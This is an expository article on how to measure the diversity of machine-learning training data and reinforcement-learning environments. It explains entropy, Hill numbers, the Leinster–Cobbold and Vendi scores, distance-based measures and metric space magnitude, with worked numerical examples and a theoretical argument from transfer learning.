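# Measuring the diversity of training data and training environments

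## What it means for training data to be diverse

A machine-learning model learns from a training set, a collection of examples such as texts, photographs or games. The diversity of a training set is the variety among those examples. Diversity matters because people use models on inputs that were not in the training set, and a model trained on only a narrow range of cases may fail on others. The simplest measure of diversity is the *distinct count*, the number of examples left after removing exact duplicates. But a model may learn more from one training set than from another with the same distinct count.

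*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for measuring diversity, compares text from one domain with text from several. The tool's developers drew sets of 1,000 lines each from the Common Pile, a large collection of text. One set contained only news, and the others mixed in further domains, including abstracts of research papers, GitHub material and YouTube. Two diversity scores rose with each added domain: the average distance between pairs of lines, and the Vendi score, which is generally higher when samples are less alike. The developers added the domains in order of their internal variety, so part of the rise may come from the later domains themselves and not from the mixing. They also trained no model on the sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would learn more from the mixed ones.

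### Datasets, environments and tests

A *training distribution* is the source of training examples, and a training set is the finite collection drawn from it. Either can lack variety. If an archive has photographs of 3,000 bird species, a sample of 50 pictures shows at most about 50 of them, and drawing more pictures helps. If the archive has only pigeons, drawing more pictures will not add other birds. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) make the related point in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* that adding text data usually increases the number of categories, or at least does not reduce it, but may leave the balance between them unchanged or worse.

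*Reinforcement learning* replaces fixed examples with an environment. A program called an agent acts in the environment and gradually learns to choose actions that get more reward. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents trained in one unchanging environment, such as a single Atari game, tend to fail after even small changes to it. Researchers therefore often use procedural generation, in which a program keeps producing new variants of the environment that differ in, for example, layout, appearance or physics. Each variant is called a *level*. A number called a seed usually determines which level is produced, so researchers can return to it later.

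The distinction between source and sample also applies to Procgen, a suite of generated video games that includes CoinRun. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which an agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels from the full range of seeds. The 200 levels are the training set, and the generator with all its seeds is the training distribution.

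A seed is an arbitrary label, so levels 17 and 18 need not resemble each other more than any other two. Some generators instead expose *generator parameters*, settings such as layout, object position or friction, which can be compared to see how two levels differ. Unlike the content of a text or photograph, what an agent encounters in a level depends on its own behaviour. An agent that always turns left explores only part of a maze, so the number of levels is at best a rough guide to the variety of its experience.

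Test cases are *in-distribution* if they come from the training distribution and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one, such as a real kitchen for a robot trained in simulation. The *generalization gap* is performance on training cases minus performance on unseen cases. An agent that finishes 90% of its training levels and 60% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only to supplement test performance, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on training and unseen cases and so has a gap of about zero.

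### Where the distinct count fails

A count of distinct items includes near-duplicates in full. Suppose a set holds a hundred copies of one weather report, each with a different date. Its distinct count is 100, although a model could learn nearly everything in it from one or two of the copies. Dividing the count by the size of the set does not help, because the share of unique items is 1 for every collection without exact duplicates, however similar its items are (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024, *Measuring Diversity*).

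Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites studies that found 3–14% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in web collections such as Common Crawl were in passages that appeared nearly word for word in several documents. Developers try to remove duplicates before training language models, but according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), even aggressive filtering leaves some near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates and pages with redundant meaning.

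The count doesn't depend on frequency either, so a rare type adds as much as a common one. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a community with 100 specimens of each of three species, which is more balanced than one with 150, 100 and 50. Both have three species and 300 specimens. So would a community of 298, 1 and 1. A model trained on one photograph of each animal in that last community would see each rare species only once, and it could label over 99% of the photographs correctly by always naming the common species.

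Variation irrelevant to the task also raises the total. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, parameters change the colours of objects and the angle of the camera. A thousand colour schemes make a thousand distinct environments, but the movements that solve the task stay the same. If colours also vary in the test, however, training with many of them may be useful because it may teach the agent to ignore colour.

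Diversity also depends on how finely one tells items apart. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, compare image datasets whose creators all claimed diverse weather. Among them, MOTSynth has nine weather categories and JHU-Crowd has three. The same street scenes could therefore contain three kinds of weather or nine, depending on which list one applies. A numerical threshold also has to be chosen. Mironov and Prokhorenkova discuss a measure equal to the size of the largest group of items in which every pair is more than a set distance apart. If the distance is too large, every collection scores 1, and if it is too small, the score is the number of unique items.

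How different two texts must be to count as distinct may even depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 educational web texts and altered them in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as dropping a few words or translating them into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the loss gradient, which determines how training on that text would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and its altered version were in several cases no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike. An English page and its German translation thus act as two samples for a small model but as closer to one for a large model, so the same dataset can have a smaller effective size for the large model.

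This is direct evidence about gradients but only indirect evidence about training. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize translations as repeats, so their training runs used exact repeats instead, which they describe as a worst case.

### Four families of measure

Three terms help explain the alternatives to counting samples. Estève and colleagues take them from a 2007 framework by the policy researcher Andy Stirling, who drew on ecology and economics. *Variety*, in Stirling's narrow sense, is the number of categories in a collection. *Balance* is how evenly the items spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from each other. Five bird species and five insect species have the same variety as ten insect species, but more disparity.

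The simplest measures of diversity count samples, words, topics, languages or levels, and they reflect only the number of types. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, also reflects balance. It is high when samples are spread evenly over many types and low when one type dominates. Someone still has to decide what the types are, and entropy does not increase when the types are more different from each other.

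Measures of similarity or distance do not need types. They usually start from an *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) that a model assigns to each sample so that similar samples get nearby vectors. A formula then turns the similarities or distances between vectors into one score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 embedding-based measures, some of which also use entropy. How well any of them works depends on the embedding. When Su and colleagues replaced an embedding of meaning with an embedding of writing style, the measures could no longer capture variety of meaning.

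*Coverage* is the share of a specified space that the training set reaches. A generator with ten layouts and ten friction settings allows 100 combinations, so a training set that contains 30 of them covers 30%. A researcher can then list the 70 missing combinations and generate them. Nguyen and Ploeger note that measures of average similarity show how alike the samples are but not what is missing. Measuring coverage requires specifying the whole space in advance, which is easy for a generator with a few settings and probably hopeless for text from the web.

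### How dataset papers have used the word

For a long time most authors who called a dataset diverse did not say which of these things they meant. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as more diverse or less biased, in papers available by September 2022. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. The word had at least five meanings:

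| What varies | Examples | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | objects, viewpoints, vocabulary, language | 58 |
| Source | websites, countries | 26 |
| Domain | academic disciplines, television genres | 18 |
| Subjects | age, gender or skin tone of the people in the data | 16 |
| Annotators | background of the people who label the data | 2 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that a large dataset is not automatically diverse, and that curators have to define diversity, collect for it and check it. Some dataset creators treated size as if it were diversity. For example, the paper introducing JHU-Crowd, a collection of crowd photographs, argued that the large number of images resulted in more varied backgrounds and scenarios. Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images, was well documented, with clear indicators such as the country of each photograph and the size and shape of the objects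 in it. Zhao and colleagues still could not tell whether the variety of objects came from deliberate sampling or was a by-product of scale.

For 48.5% of the datasets, the creators cited a newly proposed model's performance as evidence. Zhao and colleagues think this tests the wrong thing, because a model can do well by learning a shortcut. In an early dataset of questions about images, for example, a model could reach high accuracy on questions that began "Do you see a" by answering yes, without using the image.

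Later surveys found somewhat better practice, though they cover different papers. Estève and colleagues examined 308 papers on language processing from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, and found that 188 quantified diversity. The most common method was counting categories (78 papers), followed by averaging the distances between pairs (52). Only three papers used a measure of balance alone. The 188 papers contained about 80 measures under more than 100 names. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) still notes that papers do not always make clear which definition of diversity they use.

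### Describing variety and predicting performance

We can judge a diversity measure by how faithfully it describes variety or by how well it predicts what a model can do after training.

Nguyen and Ploeger suggest checking whether a measure is faithful by applying it to datasets whose diversity is already known to differ. This test doesn't require training a model. Su and colleagues ran it on, among other things, sequences of five text collections that had 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics and were otherwise as alike as possible. They then compared the order of the scores with the true order using the *Spearman correlation* (ρ), which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

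To test whether a diversity measure predicts model quality, researchers train the same kind of model on several datasets and check whether the datasets with higher scores produce better models. "Better" can mean better results on in-distribution or OOD tests, a smaller generalization gap, or higher *representation quality*, which is how useful or interpretable the model's internal features are. Researchers judge representation quality by reusing the features for a new task, training simple classifiers on them, or inspecting them. A measure that predicts one of these outcomes may not predict the others.

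A measure that tracks variety faithfully may not predict model performance, and the reverse is also true. Adding a thousand strings of random letters to a collection of textbooks makes the collection more varied, so a faithful measure should rise, but a model will learn nothing useful from the additions. For similar reasons, Nguyen and Ploeger warn that blindly optimizing a diversity score can make a dataset worse in other ways that matter, such as the relevance of its texts. Conversely, a score that rises with the length or quality of texts might predict performance very well while measuring hardly any variety. Su and colleagues raise this objection to studies that validate a measure by its correlation with performance, because the gain may result from some other factor that the measure captures. An experiment can answer the objection only to the extent that it holds size, quality and similar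 factors fixed while the variety of the data changes.

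## Formulas for diversity: entropy, similarity and distance

Suppose a training set holds four short texts: two news reports of the same storm and two recipes for the same soup. No two texts are identical, so the distinct count is 4. A *similarity function* assigns 1 to pairs of identical items and lower values to less similar pairs. Suppose it assigns 0.9 to the two reports, 0.9 to the two recipes, and 0 to any report paired with any recipe. Most readers would say the set contains two things, or slightly more. Formulas that express diversity as a number of items give this set values from 2 to 4, depending on how they account for the 0.9 similarities.

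### Entropy and effective numbers

The oldest formulas need someone to sort the items into types first. If pᵢ is the proportion of items that belong to type i, the *Shannon entropy* is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the types present. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the type of an item drawn at random, so it is 0 when there is only one type. With logarithms to base 2, eight equally common types have an entropy of 3 and sixteen have an entropy of 4.

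Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that ecologists should not treat entropy itself as a diversity. A community of sixteen equally common species is intuitively twice as diverse as one of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher. Jost instead uses the *effective number* of types, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. Since S equally common types have an entropy of log S, a community with entropy H has an effective number of exp(H). This formula and all the calculations below use natural logarithms.

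Converting entropies to effective numbers matters most when we compare collections. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared between them. Each community therefore contains half of the combined diversity, and dividing the effective numbers gives 50/100 = 0.5. Dividing the entropies gives 0.85, which wrongly suggests a large overlap. The same error occurs if we divide the entropy of a text collection by the entropy of a larger mixture.

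For the four texts, exp(H) is 4 if each text is its own type and 2 if the types are "storm" and "soup". The formula gives no basis for choosing between these two ways of defining the types.

### Hill numbers and rare types

The exponential of Shannon entropy belongs to a family of effective numbers known as *Hill numbers*, after an ecologist who described them in 1973:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number q is the *order*. At q = 0, every type counts equally, and D is the number of types. At q = 2, D is 1/Σ pᵢ². The formula is undefined at q = 1, but D approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. As q goes to infinity, D approaches 1 divided by the proportion of the most common type.

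The three communities of 300 specimens from the previous section, all with three species, show the effect of the order:

| Specimens per species | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 150, 100, 50 | 3 | 2.87 | 2.75 | 2.57 | 2 |
| 298, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A species with one specimen has a proportion of 1/300, or 0.0033. Raising this to the power 0.5 gives 0.058, about seventeen times as much, while squaring it gives about 0.00001. Orders below 1 therefore give extra weight to rare types, and orders above 1 give extra weight to common ones. Jost points out that only q = 1 weights each type exactly by its frequency.

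Which of two collections is more diverse can depend on the order q. *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) gives the example of a Caribbean coral reef. Surveyors found three fewer species there in 2005 than in 1996, so the order-0 diversity fell. At every order from 1 upwards, diversity rose by the equivalent of two to three species, because the remaining corals were spread more evenly across species. Such reversals are common. For at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs among 16 Norwegian seabed sites, which site is more diverse depends on q. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting diversity against q instead of reporting one value. A machine-learning researcher who reports only one order is also choosing how much rare types count.

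### Adding similarity: the Leinster–Cobbold formula

Hill numbers treat two species of barnacle as no more alike than a barnacle and a whale. Leinster and Cobbold remove this assumption by adding a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of types. They first calculate

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

which is the average similarity between type i and an item drawn at random. They call it the *ordinariness* of the type: it is high if the type is common or resembles common types. The diversity of order q is then

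D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

This is 1 divided by the average ordinariness, and q determines the kind of average. If different types have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill numbers. As q approaches 1, the general formula approaches exp(−Σ pᵢ log (Zp)ᵢ).

The formula also reduces the distortion from arbitrary categories, such as the lists of three and nine weather types in the previous section. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of a community of three species with proportions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Biologists then reclassify the largest species as two equally abundant ones. If the formula ignores similarity, the diversity of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the animals are the same. If it counts the two new species as 0.9 similar, diversity rises only to 1.75.

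Including similarity can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold use counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and the lower layer of a rainforest in Ecuador. When similarity is ignored, the order-2 diversity is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the lower layer. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41% in the lower layer. When species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the values become 2.43 in the canopy and 2.84 in the lower layer. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but they argue that ignoring similarity amounts to choosing 0, a value nobody believes is correct.

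Training data often have no natural types, but the formula still works if each sample is its own type with a proportion of 1/n. Each of the four texts then has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. Since all four are equally ordinary, the diversity is 1/0.475, or about 2.11, at every order.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) also combines entropy with similarity, but it applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix. The calculation for the four texts has four steps.

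1. Put the similarity of every pair into a table, the matrix K.

| | Storm 1 | Storm 2 | Soup 1 | Soup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Soup 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

2. Divide every entry by the number of items, n = 4. The diagonal entries become 0.25 and now add up to 1.

3. Find the eigenvalues λ of K/n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Multiplying K/4 by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, gives 0.475 times the same vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 0.025 times that vector. The recipes have the same two values, so the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025.

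4. Calculate exp(−Σ λ log λ). The entropy of the four eigenvalues is 0.892, and its exponential is about 2.44.

We can use eigenvalues in place of proportions because they add up to 1, as the diagonal entries do, and none is negative. Negative eigenvalues are ruled out only if the similarity function is *positive semidefinite*. The most common choice for text, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, has this property. Roughly speaking, the eigenvalue of 0.475 represents what the two storm reports share, and the eigenvalue of 0.025 represents how they differ.

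Friedman and Dieng prove that the score is n if all n items are completely dissimilar and 1 if all are identical. They also prove that replacing two identical items with one item of double the weight leaves the score unchanged. Adding a copy can still change the score. A second copy of the first storm report brings the set to five items and lowers the score to 2.37, because storms now outnumber soups. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, count this as a defect because they think a duplicate should not change diversity. For training data, the objection is persuasive only if frequency doesn't matter. Someone who wants a score that falls when one topic crowds out the others has reason to prefer the Vendi score.

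Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

They show that if different types are completely dissimilar, and items of the same type identical, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the proportions of the types. The Vendi scores are then the Hill numbers, even though nobody has told the formula what the types are. For the four texts, the results are:

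| Measure | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 4 | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.11 |
| Leinster–Cobbold diversity | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

At order 0, the Vendi score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which here is 4, the same as the distinct count. Low orders thus give more weight to small eigenvalues, but a small eigenvalue can come from a rare type or from slight differences within a common one. Pasarkar and Dieng saw this problem with simulated shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. Removing a shape that made up about 1% of the samples clearly changed the scores of order 0.5 and 1, but had little effect at order 0.1, apparently because the common shapes also varied a good deal. It also had little effect at infinite order, where the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The best order for finding rare cases therefore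 depends on how much the common ones vary. Pasarkar and Dieng nevertheless recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for judging the diversity of image generators.

### Why the values differ

The difference between 2.44 and 2.11 already appears in a single pair of texts. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1/0.95 = 1.05 items under the Leinster–Cobbold formula and 1.22 under the order-1 Vendi score. The Vendi score is higher because the pair's normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.05, and entropy gives small values disproportionate weight: −0.05 log 0.05 is about three times as large as −0.95 log 0.95. The full set contains two such pairs, with no similarity between one pair and the other, so both results double.

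At order 2, Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of all pairs, including each item paired with itself. The Vendi score is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity of the same pairs. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81, so the texts count as less alike, and the Vendi score is 2.21, compared with 2.11 for Leinster–Cobbold diversity.

A larger difference appears when items vary in several independent features. Friedman and Dieng use toy items with a shape and a colour, and set the similarity to 1 if two items share both, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. Suppose one collection has equal numbers of red squares and blue circles, and another has equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The average similarity is 0.5 in both, so each has a Leinster–Cobbold diversity of 2. The order-1 Vendi score is 2 for the first collection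 and 2.83 for the second. A model trained on the first collection cannot learn whether a label refers to colour or shape, so the extra 0.83 reflects a difference that could matter in training.

For plain near-duplicates like the storm reports, neither value is more correct. The Vendi score gives more weight to small differences, which is an advantage if the differences are informative and a drawback if they are only in wording.

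### Distances, clusters and subsets

Many researchers use simpler formulas based on the distances between items. For the four texts, the distance dᵢⱼ is 1 minus the similarity sᵢⱼ, which gives 0.1 between texts in the same pair and 1 between texts in different pairs. Su and colleagues collect all the formulas in the following table except facility location, a standard tool for choosing subsets of data.

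| Measure | Formula | Value for the four texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ over all pairs i < j | 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | (1/n) · Σᵢ (smallest dᵢⱼ with j ≠ i) | 0.10 |
| Minimum spanning tree | total length of the shortest network of links that connects all items | 1.20 |
| Graph entropy | −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ log fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ | 3.41 |
| Partition entropy | −Σ f log f, where f is the share of items in each cluster | 0.69 with two clusters |
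| Cluster inertia | sum of squared distances from each item's vector to the centre of its cluster | 0.20 with two clusters |
| Facility location | Σᵢ (largest sᵢⱼ with j in the subset), over all items i in the pool | 3.8 for one report and one recipe, 2 for both reports |

*Mean pairwise distance* is the most common of these measures in research on text, but groups of near-duplicates barely change it. In a large set with many groups, nearly all pairs consist of items from different groups, so the average stays high even if each group is one item repeated. Friedman and Dieng found an example when they compared 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators. Molecules from a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical generator, had one of the highest average distances (0.871, in a range from 0.856 to 0.874). The same sample had the lowest Vendi score, 251, while the other generators scored between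 475 and 537. Friedman and Dieng found a number of exact duplicates in the sample.

If all embeddings have length 1 and similarity is their dot product, the average similarity of all pairs is the squared length of the average embedding. This measure misses so much because two datasets of the same size with the same average embedding then have the same mean pairwise distance, however differently their items are spread around that average. The Task2Vec diversity coefficient, which later evidence on web text relies on, also averages distances, but between batches of data.

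*Nearest-neighbour distance* has the opposite problem. It falls to 0 if every item has one exact copy, even in a set that covers a thousand subjects. It also does not change when whole groups move closer together. If the reports and recipes were 0.2 apart instead of 1, the result would still be 0.1. A variant included in the *emb-diversity* tool uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 2, the value for the four texts rises from 0.1 to 1, so the choice of k can affect the result more than the data does. NovelSum, a more recent measure for fine-tuning data, instead adjusts distances for how crowded each region is.

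Adding an exact duplicate usefully does not change the length of a *minimum spanning tree*, but adding almost any other item increases it, so lengths are comparable only between sets of equal size. *Graph entropy*, a sum over all items that is high when each item is about equally far from all the others, has the same limitation. It also does not change when all distances are multiplied by the same number, because the formula divides each distance by a total. A hundred paraphrases of one sentence, all 0.01 apart, would score the same as a hundred unrelated texts, all 1 apart.

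To calculate *partition entropy*, a researcher groups the embeddings with a clustering algorithm and takes the Shannon entropy of the cluster sizes, so no one has to label the types. (With an environment generator, one can apply entropy directly to the parameter settings.) Partition entropy does not depend on how far apart the clusters are or how much items differ within them. Its value also changes with the number of clusters; for the four texts, two clusters give an effective number of 2 and four clusters give 4. *Cluster inertia* measures the differences within clusters, but it stays the same if the clusters move apart.

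*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to 73 website designs. The researchers sorted the designs into six types, counted each design that fitted none of them as its own type, and obtained effective numbers of 8.0 at order 1 and 6.0 at order 2. The order-2 Vendi score for the same designs was 12.0 (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 15.0). At least part of the difference must come from variation within the six types, which the clustering discards.

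*Facility location* instead measures how well a subset represents a larger pool. For each item in the pool, it takes the similarity to the closest match in the subset, then adds these values up. A subset of one storm report and one recipe scores 3.8 out of 4 on our four texts, while a subset of two storm reports contains nothing similar to the recipes. The measure can't be used to detect that the pool itself is narrow, because if we treat a whole dataset as both subset and pool, each item matches itself and the score is always n. Rare kinds of items also have little effect on the score. In a pool of 1,000 texts, leaving the only poem out of the subset lowers the score by at most 1 point.

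### Metric space magnitude

Every distance-based judgment depends on scale. From far away the four texts look like one point, from closer up like two, and from very close like four. *Metric space magnitude* is a formula that produces this whole series of answers. Limbeck and colleagues turn each distance into a similarity exp(−t·dᵢⱼ), where a larger t means looking more closely. They put the similarities into a matrix Z, invert it, and add up all the entries of the inverse:

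Magnitude at scale t = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Z⁻¹)ᵢⱼ

For the four texts, the magnitude grows as follows:

| Scale t | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1.05 | 1.51 | 2.47 | 2.92 | 3.97 |

Limbeck and colleagues use the area under this curve as a single score. They stop near the scale at which the magnitude reaches 95% of the number of items (t ≈ 29 for the four texts). When they compare several datasets, they use the median of the datasets' stopping points so that all the curves cover the same range.

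Z has no inverse if two items are identical, so one has to remove exact duplicates first. Magnitude therefore does not depend on how often an item occurs. A set with 298 copies of one photograph and one copy each of two others has the same magnitude as a set with 100 copies of each of the three. Limbeck and colleagues think duplicates should make no difference, but this is a disadvantage for anyone who suspects that a training set is unbalanced.

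### Computing cost

Most of these measures start from the similarity or distance between every pair of items. The matrix of these values has 100 million entries for 10,000 items and a trillion for a million items. Computing the eigenvalues of an n by n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the dataset makes this step take eight times as long.

The Vendi score is faster to compute when the similarity is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors and d is small. Let X be the matrix with one row for each of the n items and one column for each dimension. The n by n similarity matrix XXᵀ/n has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the d by d matrix XᵀX/n, so the smaller matrix gives the exact score. For 10,000 texts with 384-dimensional embeddings, a 384 by 384 matrix is enough, and the work grows only in proportion to n. This doesn't work for similarity functions that are not dot products of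 short vectors, such as exp(−t·d), where d is the distance between two items. The order-2 score still takes fairly little compute for these functions because it needs only the average squared similarity and no eigenvalues. For other orders, Pasarkar and Dieng suggest using a random subset, which loses some accuracy.

Su and colleagues timed the measures on 10,000 vectors with 384 dimensions. Mean pairwise distance took about 9.6 seconds, the Vendi score about 0.3 seconds using the shortcut, the minimum spanning tree about 34 seconds, and the area under the magnitude curve over 17 minutes. With 100,000 vectors, the *emb-diversity* developers ran out of memory computing the minimum spanning tree on a machine with 200 gigabytes.

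Short vectors also limit the score. A d by d matrix has only d eigenvalues, so a Vendi score based on 384-dimensional embeddings cannot exceed 384, however many texts the dataset has. In practice, scores are often far below the limit. Friedman and Dieng measured CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 2,048-dimensional embeddings from an image classifier and got a score of 19.5. By the classifier's standard of similarity, the photographs are as spread out as about twenty wholly unrelated ones would be. This does not imply that twenty photographs could replace the dataset for training.

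### The judgment in the similarity function

When Friedman and Dieng compared the same CIFAR-10 photographs by their raw pixels instead of a classifier's embeddings, the diversity score fell from 19.5 to 3.5. Pixel similarity mainly reflects brightness and colour, whereas the embeddings reflect something closer to the subject of the picture.

The choice of embedding can change the result of a comparison as well as the size of the numbers. *emb-diversity* compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the generated ones. With an embedding of writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. The generated essays were therefore only slightly less diverse in meaning but much less diverse in style. The meaning scores are not comparable with the style scores, because they come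 from different embedding models.

Diversity scores also depend on the baseline similarity that an embedding model assigns to unrelated texts. Suppose another model gave the four texts the same 0.9 within each pair, but 0.5 instead of 0 between a report and a recipe, perhaps because all four are in English. The order-1 Vendi score would fall from 2.44 to 2.12 and the Leinster–Cobbold diversity from 2.11 to 1.38. Effective numbers from different embedding models are therefore not on a common scale, although all are nominally numbers of items. Data preparation can also change the scores. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, the order-2 score of the 73 websites rose from 12.0 for full pages to 16.3 when the researchers kept only the shallowest crop of each page.

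Leinster and Cobbold accept the objection that this makes diversity subjective. They argue that diversity depends on which characteristics one considers important, and that a similarity function at least makes the choice explicit. For example, strains of the malaria parasite look nearly identical when their whole genomes are compared. But a researcher studying how the immune system recognizes the parasite should compare only the genes responsible for that recognition, and will find much more diversity.

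The characteristics of training data that matter are those that affect what a model learns, and these are harder to identify than a set of genes. An embedding model may rate two arithmetic problems as very similar because both are about apples, although one requires addition and the other division. This is one motivation for G-Vendi, which applies the Vendi formula to the samples' loss gradients instead of their embeddings.

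## Mathematical arguments that diverse training helps

Theorems about learning can suggest what a diversity measure should track to predict performance on new inputs. But they concern learners much simpler than a modern language model, and they don't all suggest the same quantity.

### Training tasks that share features

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study models that learn features on some tasks and reuse them on a new task with few examples. For instance, a network trained to recognize a hundred common diseases in X-rays might reuse its features for a rare one. Every task in their model has the same two-part structure. A function called the *representation* turns an input of d numbers into r features, where r is usually much smaller than d. A simpler function, specific to the task, turns the features into an answer. Learning has two stages:

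1. Using n examples from each of t training tasks, find the representation and the t task functions that together give the lowest training error.
2. Keep the representation fixed, and use m examples of the new task to find only its task function.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is then very likely to be at most

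(1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)) + √(C(F) / m)

C(H) and C(F) measure how complex the available representations and task functions are, and ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. The part divided by ν is the error from an imperfect representation. The rest is the error from learning the new task function from m examples, which diversity does not reduce. If the training data are plentiful and diverse, only this second error remains. For logistic regression, it is about √(r/m), compared with √(d/m) for learning the new task from scratch. With 1,000 inputs (d) and ten features (r), the bound is ten times lower.

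To define ν, Tripuraneni and colleagues compare two errors that a wrong representation can cause: its average extra error on the training tasks, and its extra error on the worst possible new task. The training tasks are *(ν, ε)-diverse* if every representation satisfies

worst-case extra error ≤ (average extra training error) / ν + ε

When ν is small, a representation may fit the training tasks well and still fail on a new one. If the task functions are linear, each is a vector α of r weights, one per feature. In that case, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average task covariance, (1/t) Σ ααᵀ. The eigenvalues measure how much the training tasks use each direction in feature space, where a direction is a feature or a combination of features.

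If all weight vectors have length 1, these eigenvalues add up to 1, and the Vendi score of the tasks is computed from them, with the dot product of weight vectors as the similarity. The theorem, however, uses only the smallest eigenvalue.

### An example with ten features

Suppose there are ten features and 100 training tasks, each of which depends on a single feature.

| Tasks per feature | Eigenvalues | Effective number (order 1) | Smallest eigenvalue |
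|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each feature | ten of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 11 for nine features, 1 for the tenth | nine of 0.11, one of 0.01 | 9.3 | 0.01 |
| 11 or 12 for nine features, 0 for the tenth | eight of 0.11, one of 0.12, one of 0 | 9.0 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, the effective number falls by only 7%, but the representation part of the bound becomes ten times larger. Since that part shrinks with the square root of n, returning it to its original size takes a hundred times as many examples per training task. Changing the order of the Vendi score doesn't help, because all orders from 0 to infinity give values between 9.1 and 10 for the second row. In the third row, the theorem gives no guarantee.

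The factor of ten comes from how many training tasks depend on the tenth feature. In the second row, a representation that lacks this feature fails on one training task in 100, so the average training error rises by only a hundredth of the error on that task. A new task that depends on the feature has the whole error, which is 100 times the average. In the first row, the representation fails on ten training tasks in 100, so the ratio is only 10.

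This is a worst case. If new tasks use the features as often as the training tasks did, only one in 100 needs the tenth feature, and average performance hardly depends on it. In that case, entropy may be an adequate guide. The smallest eigenvalue matters more when a model has to handle tasks that were rare in training.

Adding useful training data can also make the bound worse. Adding 100 tasks that use only the nine common features halves the smallest eigenvalue to 0.005. The learner loses no information and has twice as many examples, but the representation part of the bound rises by between 41% and 100%. The theorem relies on the average error over all training tasks, and each added task dilutes the tenth feature's contribution to that average. We should therefore not read the bound as a forecast of the actual error.

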